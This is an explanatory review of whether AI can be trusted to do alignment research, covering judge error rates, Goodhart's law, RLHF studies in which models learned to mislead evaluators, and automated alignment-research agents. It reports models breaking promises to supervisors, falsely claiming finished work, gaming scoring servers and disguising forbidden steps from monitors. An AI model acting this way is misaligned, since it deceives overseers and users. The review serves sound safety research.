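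Telling them apart requires measuring f by giving the judge proposals that the testers know to be bad. To be 95% confident that f is no higher than 0.01%, the testers would need to see the judge reject about 30,000 of these proposals without a mistake. Collecting that many would be hard because the field has so few worked examples, and the proposals would also have to resemble what the AI writes.

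In many fields, judges learn how often they are wrong by seeing how things turn out. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a researcher's note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that alignment may lack tasks that give such feedback safely.

Requiring approval from several judges can also reduce false acceptances. If the judges are lenient and their errors are independent, the share of accepted proposals that are good rises from 9% with one judge to 50% with two and 91% with three, although three judges would accept only about one proposal in 91,000. The gain is much smaller if the judges share the same blind spots, and there is none if they approve exactly the same proposals. For this reason, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* treats repeated checks of one candidate as dependent. Majority voting over such checks raises the limit on precision only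 if it increases false acceptances by a smaller factor than true ones.

AI judges seem to be less independent of one another than human judges are. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. The overlap between two AI reviewers' criticisms was 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. The study didn't measure which bad papers the reviewers would have approved, but reviewers who notice the same problems probably also miss many of the same ones.

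Proposals can share errors as well. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system writing ten papers, each giving evidence that the system's successor is not scheming. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, there is at least a 10% chance that all ten are wrong.

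This limits one of the remedies that Leike suggests in *Alignment is not solved*, which is to let models try many things, filter the findings, and ask the models to replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication can catch flukes, but if the AI misunderstands what an experiment shows, it may misunderstand it every time. When a commenter raised the problem of correlated errors, Leike agreed that it was a concern. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice shared errors and prompt the models to avoid them. The remedy therefore still depends on human judges.

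### Does solving alignment without AI require the same judgement?

Carlsmith considers an argument that people must already be fairly good judges of alignment research. If human researchers could solve alignment on their own, however slowly, they would have to evaluate their own and one another's work and recognise a solution when they had one. So anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI seems to assume that people can judge alignment research. An alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, so direct human evaluation might be enough, or close to enough, for its work too.

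Carlsmith cautions that this assumes only that people can judge other people's work, where they often have good evidence of the author's intentions.

By the formula, if half of researchers' proposals are good, about 91% of those the lenient judge (f = 1%) accepts would be good. If the same judge read proposals from an AI that gets only 1% right, the figure would be 9%, even though the judge would be no worse at reading proposals. A community of such judges might well make progress on its own, because most of the reliability would come from the researchers writing the proposals. So one can consistently believe that people could solve alignment without AI but could not safely pick out the good proposals from an AI's output.

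Judges can get some evidence about how an AI worked. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports a test by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden methodological failures in AI-produced research. On a balanced set of cases, auditors were right 53.7% of the time when they had only the manuscript, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when they also had records of the work behind it. Even with those records, if the errors fell equally on good and bad work, r would be only about four times f. At a p of 1%, r must be about 900 times f for nine in ten acceptances to be good.

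Human researchers working without AI might also have much more time. Bowkis and colleagues point out that fields such as physics progressed despite many misjudgements because later work corrected them. Recognising a solution after decades of criticism is easier than deciding this month whether to rely on a new proposal. But Carlsmith wants to automate alignment research largely because we may not have decades.

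The argument also has no force for anyone who doubts that people could solve alignment at all. Carlsmith cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long been pessimistic about AI risk. Yudkowsky says that effective altruists, whose movement has put much effort into AI safety, spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano. He considers both of them honest, so ruling out deliberate deception was not enough for people to work out who was right. He expects judging AI systems that may be lying to be harder still. Carlsmith grants that if such disagreements lasted through far more research, some of the people making critical decisions could remain wrong about alignment however much time they had.

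## Proposals that look good and are not

An AI's proposals can mislead a judge even if the AI never lies, because developers may keep the proposals the judge likes best or train the AI to write more like them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The judge's approval is a measure of whether a proposal is sound, but selecting or training for approval favours proposals that fool the judge as well as sound ones.

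A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that

score = quality + error

where the error is the judge's mistake about that proposal. Let quality and error vary independently, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the developers pick a proposal at random, the judge's error is zero on average. If they collect 1,000 proposals and keep the one with the highest score, it will score about 4.6 on average, and half of that will be error. They still do well, because the winner's quality of about 2.3 is far above average. They would only go wrong by believing the 4.6.

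Large errors do more damage. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 contains a trick that adds ten points to the score and nothing to the quality. The chance that at least one proposal has the trick is about 1% in a batch of ten but over 99% in a batch of 5,000, where a proposal with the trick will almost certainly score highest. Training can have a similar effect. RLHF shifts a model towards whatever scored well, so a trick that the model first produces by accident can become common in its output.

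Wentworth thought the main problem with Leike's plan was that rewarding proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies for fooling the reviewer. Christiano replied that it was unclear how much Goodhart's law would matter for alignment research, since that depends on how easy the work is to judge.

### The counting argument

Another participant in the 2022 discussion tried to estimate how rare good proposals are. There are 2^10,000 possible strings of 10,000 bits. Perhaps 2^1,000 of them are coherent English, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 are proposals that would really work. These numbers were guesses for the sake of argument. If an AI's output is a random draw from the proposals that look promising, the chance that it works is

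2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100 ≈ 8 × 10^−31

Wentworth made the same argument without numbers, by imagining every possible ten-page document. Each additional complicated requirement cuts the number of suitable documents exponentially. Being good is an additional requirement beyond looking good, so documents that only look good far outnumber those that are also good.

All 2^200 proposals already look good, so choosing among them by appearance cannot help. The participant who supplied the numbers thought that developers might still find the missing information somewhere else. One place to look is the AI's own tendencies. Let g be the average chance that the AI writes any particular sound proposal, and b the average chance that it writes any particular unsound one that looks promising. Then:

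sound : unsound ≈ (2^100 × g) : (2^200 × b)

For even odds, g has to be 2^100 times b. An author who reasons carefully can have a preference that strong. Plausible but invalid proofs must vastly outnumber valid ones, yet competent mathematicians mostly write valid proofs because they don't choose them at random. The count determines the odds only if g and b are about equal. But training on approval alone gives no direct reason for g to exceed b, because both kinds of proposal earn the same reward.

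Christiano objected that the argument applies just as well to human authors, implying that people who set out to write convincing alignment work will nearly always produce something plausible and wrong. He thought this was partly true and partly not, and that it would be more informative to imagine delegating the work to sociopathic people than to count documents. Wentworth answered that people who write their own proposals can observe their own reasoning as well as the finished text. They can also explain that reasoning to others, and he thought people find it harder to fake a whole line of thought than a result. He expected an AI to think so differently from people that it might find a human-readable argument easier to fake than to follow. Another participant added that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them for looking sound while being unsound.

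Christiano also complained that the argument ignores how good the judge is. If a much better judge were fooled by only 2^150 proposals instead of 2^200, the chance that a random draw works would still be only about one in 10^15. The conclusion barely changes until the judge is almost perfect, which Christiano thought was obviously wrong. Wentworth replied that the judge's intelligence was not a key consideration, and agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement.

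They also disagreed about how much longer evaluation would help. Christiano accepted that when the evaluation is short, fooling a judge is easier than doing good work. He thought doing good work would quickly become easier in a long evaluation where equally well-informed critics pointed out holes, although this would vary with the kind of work. The other participant guessed that 2^300 bad proposals might get past a training loop, 2^250 past a day of Christiano's attention, 2^200 past a month of it and 2^150 past five years, and thought the core point still applied.

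Wentworth counts how many misleading proposals exist, while Christiano asks how much effort it takes to produce one. A false argument that has to withstand a month of expert criticism needs an answer to every objection, and a true argument often has those answers without extra work. Christiano's view seems the better guide to what an AI will write, but it is less reassuring about RLHF, which needs tens of thousands of comparisons. That usually means short evaluations, and he agrees that evaluators are easier to fool in those.

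One participant suggested training the AI only to imitate existing alignment research, so that training would not reward it for fooling reviewers into approving its work. But its work would be about as unreliable as the research it copied, and people would still have to decide which parts to believe.

### The client and the expert

Wentworth later argued that delegation could fail even with an honest and capable AI. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with "The Expert", a comedy video in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes it can be done in principle. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position, and he expects their ignorance to limit the results more than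 any weakness in the AI.

In Wentworth's main example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its proposed action. The model only predicts what text would likely follow such a question on the internet. A colleague uses interpretability tools, which partly reveal what goes on inside a model, and finds no sign of a plan to deceive anyone. Their boss decides to trust the answer. The colleague is right that there is no such plan, but misses that the answer has nothing to do with whether people would be happy. Wentworth guesses that at least 30% of the people who want to delegate alignment to AI would notice this mistake, and he expects real ones to be subtler.

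Looking for a better expert doesn't solve the problem, because recognising experts takes expertise. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who says people who can't program can't tell who the good programmers are. Someone who rates an AI's answers during RLHF has the same difficulty, and may reward confident nonsense as readily as expert work. Trial and error doesn't help if the client never realises anything has gone wrong.

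People often delegate work they couldn't do themselves, but they are protected only because bad work eventually shows and society can survive the failures that reveal it. Patients can't judge a surgeon's technique and passengers can't inspect an aircraft, so they rely on other experts, on hospitals counting deaths, and on investigators examining crashes. If a claim that an advanced AI will not turn on its developers is wrong, we may not find out until it is too late to correct the mistake. The everyday examples therefore support delegating many parts of alignment research, such as writing the code for an experiment, but not the evaluation of this claim.

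A later reviewer of the essay thought Wentworth had neglected the main reason for hope, which is that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, good ideas would have no advantage in open debate, and somebody who had fully solved alignment would be no more convincing than somebody who had not. The reviewer thought delegation could bring some benefit if people moved one step at a time, reflected at length on each proposal and had strong guardrails against deception, which nobody yet knew how to build. An AI company in a hurry might instead ask its own AI about alignment and act on an overconfident plan.

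Wentworth's preferred remedy is for the people in charge to learn more about alignment themselves. He expects even partial knowledge to help, so his position is less absolute than the video suggests. A client who knows which questions to ask will still miss some failures, but fewer than one who doesn't.

### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval can make an AI more convincing without making it more accurate. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

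The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the text. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they were paid more for correct judgements. For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site and the other on people's judgements of similar answers. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed two simple tests, chosen to imitate how the students checked code.

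RLHF raised approval in all three experiments and barely changed how often the models were right.

| Experiment | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
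| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false acceptance rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the middle row, judges of the trained model did worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The models' mistakes were harder to see after training. Before, a model might defend one answer and end up arguing for the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable, including made-up statistics that one reader found persuasive. The wrong programs often passed every test a judge wrote, and their tangled structure made them hard to follow. When the researchers trained a model on actual correctness instead, its wrong answers fooled people far less often.

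In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and re-ran one of the three experiments, the one with the general reward model. They found that the training program had cut the texts so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model never saw the text. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could only learn to sound right. In their re-run, it gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

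When Chandna and colleagues gave a newer model and the reward model the full text, and let the newer model reason before answering, the newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the shortened text, it learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human judges or re-run the other two experiments. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but think the flaws exaggerated the effect.

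The original researchers stood by their claim in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that many companies shorten texts in training, and that they themselves had withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where raters can often tell a good answer from a bad one. But they are still evidence that people can approve more wrong answers after training when the reward can't distinguish right from wrong and the AI can't easily find the right answer. Reviewers of an ambitious alignment proposal may be in much the same position as a reward model that has never seen the text.

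### Working for the grader

A model that has learned to please its grader can be hard to tell from one that aims to do the task well, because both behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what the model believed about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a reinforcement learning run that trained only for capabilities and included no safety training.

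They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy learned that an automated grader rewarded a certain coding style while OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured:

gap = (use of the style when the grader likes it and leadership does not) − (use of the style when leadership likes it and the grader does not)

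A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences over the user's. The comparison needs a grader and a user with opposed preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's taste might reasonably apply it to users as well.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run, whether the other party was the leadership, users or a fictional European law. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The gaps between those other parties changed much less. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

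In another experiment, which tested honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using it. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the opposite. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time in the same two conditions. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the model described its own plan as explicit deception and then carried it out.

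These were unreleased versions without safety training, and the graders were automated, so the results do not show how a finished model would treat a human reviewer. But they suggest why a model's good record may be weak evidence. If a developer rewarded a model like the late one for alignment proposals that reviewers approved, it might write sound proposals only where it expected reviewers to spot a flaw. Tests are also getting harder to disguise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the company's own report, in which 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and acted on that belief, against 32–36% for three earlier models.

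### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also want approval, and they make mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this problem will be worse in AI research, even if the AI has no hidden aims. Part of their argument is that training on approval creates optimisation pressure that leaves the mistakes reviewers tend to miss and could make them harder to find over time. Human researchers also learn to satisfy reviewers, but that is not the only way they learn.

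AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who noticed the filename could fix it in seconds. Language models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from details that people would not notice, so a model might also recognise a test from wording that looks innocent to every human reader.

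The number of proposals adds to the difficulty, because hurried reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. Some of the errors they miss will affect later work. For example, if an AI invents a flawed measure of alignment and other agents spend months improving their scores on it, the flaw affects all their results. AI-written papers may also have more errors in common than human-written papers do.

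Finally, some arguments may be impossible for people to follow. An AI might rely on concepts that have no human equivalent, or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. This matters most for systems well beyond human level. It also has the least evidence so far, while the other parts of the case already have some support.

Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, and tests on programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of these tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. They also cite *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes everyday use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that on large or hard-to-check tasks, the models often skipped the difficult parts and wrote a summary that implied they had done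 everything. When he asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted they had not.

Greenblatt also tried using a second copy of the model as a reviewer, which worked reasonably well in simple cases. In harder ones, the first copy's summary sometimes convinced the reviewer, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated could get better reviews than runs that made more progress. He thinks AI systems are getting better at making their work look good faster than they are getting better at doing it, at least where checking is difficult. The evidence is mostly his own experience, and he says he uses the models for unusually hard tasks. He suspects that training has rewarded the appearance of success, and does not think the models are deliberately sabotaging anything.

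Newer models do better on some of these measures. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to Anthropic's published test results, puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 belongs to a smaller class of model, so not all of the difference is progress over time. But Anthropic also describes sycophancy (flattery) and hallucination (made-up facts) as "markedly improved" between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. However, Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.5, than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

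Faults are easier to train away when someone can measure them. For example, a tester can compare a summary of a program with the program itself and count the false statements. In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would be much reduced within a year, but he thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

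Evidence from November fits that forecast. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were barely relevant and treating small variations on existing work as new. A reviewer would need to know the field well to notice either problem.

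## Which alignment research can be checked, and what automated researchers have shown

How easily a judge can spot a flawed proposal depends partly on what they can check it against. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

"Number-go-up" research is the easiest to judge, because it mainly comes down to whether a quantitative measure improved. If a new training recipe halves the number of invented facts in a model's answers, anyone who trusts the count can see that the recipe had an effect. Ordinary empirical science takes more judgement, because researchers and their readers have to work out what an experiment's result means and whether something else could explain it. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is like this. People have a good record of evaluating this kind of science, so he is fairly optimistic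 that they can evaluate it when AI systems do the work. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak form of evaluation.

Following Leike, Bowkis and colleagues place individual tasks, rather than whole pieces of research, on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Success on a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, is a matter of judgement, and reasonable experts may disagree.

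Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people rarely get it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task "hard-to-supervise" only if human judgement of it is systematically wrong. They use this distinction to answer the argument that, because AI systems already write well and writing is fuzzy, more training on checkable tasks might make them good at fuzzy research too. They reply that people can judge writing reliably, which gives developers a good training signal for it. The quality of AI writing is therefore poor evidence of how well AI systems will do tasks that people misjudge.

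The two classifications fit together roughly like this:

| Kind of research | An alignment example | What a judge can check | What remains fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored by a number | Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels | Whether the score rose | Whether the score measures what people care about |
| Empirical science | Training a small model to deceive, then testing which methods catch it | Whether the result holds up when others repeat the experiment | How much the result reveals about a more advanced AI |
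| Conceptual research | Arguing that a debate between two AI systems would lead a human listener to the truth | Whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true and complete |

The fuzzy parts of alignment research are often hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues contrast alignment research with research on making AI more capable, where developers can train a model, measure it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can only measure stand-ins for the behaviour they care about.

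Even work that looks crisp contains small judgements. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI agent searching another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situations, how to read the transcripts and how to present the results. Each choice affects whether the experiment is valid, but a judge given only the final score can't see these choices.

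### Nine agents and a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving AI agents at Anthropic an alignment problem whose solutions could be scored. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a large, strong model using only labels from a smaller, weaker one. The small model stands in for people supervising future AI systems more capable than themselves, and its labels are often wrong. If the large model copies those labels exactly, it ends up no better than the small one, so a good method has to draw out abilities that the small model lacks.

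The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student scores 75% after learning from the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's labels were as useful as correct ones.

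The researchers used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, sharing their findings and code. Within five days they reached 0.97, after about 800 hours of combined work that cost roughly $18,000.

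The comparison favours the agents in two ways. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adapting known methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions to a scoring server. The server hid the correct labels, but hundreds of hours of guessing and scoring would let anyone adapt to a test, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited submissions made the test set more like a practice set. Still, the gap is large, and the agents closed most of it without anyone telling them what to try at each step.

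According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, people gave each agent a slightly different, deliberately vague prompt as a starting point. When Wen and colleagues left out these starting points, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. In early trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents free to organise their own work.

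Most of the winning ideas were easy to understand. One method trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and recovered 0.68 of the gap. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. This supports Leike's principle that checking is easier than producing, for a problem where scoring the results had already covered much of the checking. Wen and colleagues expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

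The researchers took two methods that the agents had developed on chatbot answers, adjusted some settings, and used them to judge mathematical solutions and computer programs. The best method worked on both, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports a PGR of 0.94 for mathematics and only 0.47 for code. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on code.

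Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's production training system to try one of the better methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original setting, on Claude Sonnet 4. The result improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they drew out the larger model's judgements poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between two answers. But they also observe that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. They tested only one method at this scale, so others might still work.

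The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, which made the teacher's labels unnecessary. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others re-trained with many random starting points and kept the highest-scoring result, or worked out some of the hidden labels from changes in the score. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts. When they blocked some, the agents found others, and limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

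Wen and colleagues found that some shortcuts on mathematics and code still worked on separate test data with harder or unfamiliar questions, presumably because that data had the same hidden patterns. A judge looking only at the score would have accepted these shortcuts. The researchers caught them because they examined how the agents had obtained the score and because the shortcuts were simple enough to recognise. They recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

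### Ten failures with benchmarks

Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the approach to problems closer to everyday alignment work. It covered ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy, compliance with harmful requests and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small open-weight model.

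A separate group of agents first surveyed the published research. Each agent then proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. The agents had to write the paper before seeing any results so that they could not invent a justification afterwards. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results as they went.

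Chen and colleagues took more care over the score this time. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For every benchmark, they calculated the share of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so the agents could not do well by improving only the easiest benchmark. For example, a method that closed 90%, 90% and 0% of the distance on three benchmarks would score 0, although the ordinary average is 60%. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

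The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the distance, with 82% for deception. To check that the agents had changed the model's behaviour and not just its scores, the researchers also tested each failure on a benchmark the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases when an automated auditor called Petri tested the models in adversarial conversations. Using several benchmarks mattered, because the improvement did not carry over when agents optimised only one.

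For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and improve it. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

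The researchers do not regard this as a direct comparison, with good reason, since the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods on each of those seven failures, compared with between one and seven human ideas. If every idea had the same chance of being the best for its failure, the agents would still have had about a 77% chance of winning all seven. The study is better evidence that agents can supply and test many ideas cheaply than that their individual ideas are better than humans'. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

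Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas. These did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Even the agents that chose their own direction relied on human ideas, because both sets of runs began with the survey of published research, and the agents often converged on an established technique. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one published approach. An expert's suggestion may add little when there is a good benchmark and the literature already contains many methods.

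The researchers found less cheating than in April. They used one AI monitor to check each method's code before training and another to check that the code matched the agent's paper. Afterwards they scanned the full record of every run, including the agents' written reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%, and excluded those runs. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden step from the monitor. Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

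The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors recognised. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score might manipulate the tests or tamper with the scoring. The monitors and agents were also copies of the same model, so they may have shared some blind spots.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, the job of aligning an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best solution, which used only about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the distance to a perfect safety score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

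This is the closest the study comes to an alignment MVP, in which one generation of AI helps to align the next, but it measured only the ten chosen failures. The agent was also optimising the Petri score. In the main experiments, no agent had tried to improve that score, so Petri was an independent test and a good result on it was more informative.

### Questions without a benchmark

The same model did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer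 resemble its training data. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and more money for experiments. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised poorly chosen data, conclusions that went well beyond the evidence, and writing so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered.

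The agents failed despite their technical skill. They surveyed the literature, rented and repaired computing equipment and ran hundreds of experiments, all without help. The human researchers thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the ones they had first considered themselves. But the agents abandoned these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data, failed, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

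Kirgis and colleagues also gave each agent an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. Across fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the complaints that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than changing their approach, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside AI reviewing tools. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

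This result doesn't show whether the AI reviewer can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have judged them correctly. A better test would include good papers as well. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer able to recognise good research reliably could be used to train better AI researchers.

The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Either could have made them harsher. Bias alone probably does not explain the verdicts, because the agents' own AI reviewer also kept rejecting the papers, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. The reviewers also praised parts of the work, including the literature surveys. A blind reviewer might have given a higher mark but probably would not have accepted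 either paper.

The larger weakness is that the experiment covered only two questions. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and found nearly all the same problems. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), two members of the team disclose that they are known for their position in the debate over AI systems that improve themselves. The full paper describes this position as doubt that such improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They took some care to limit the effect of their views, for example by including colleagues who disagreed with them.

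The comparison with Chen and colleagues is suggestive because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8. In one, the agents received a score after every attempt and improved steadily for two days. In the other, the agent had no feedback on whether a direction was promising, and it gave up on its best ideas within hours. The studies differed in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled test, but it fits the view that the difficulty lies as much in judging research as in doing it.

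A measurable goal does not guarantee success, though. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one people recently published. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and the agents had never seen it. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew about the technique did better but did not fully match it.

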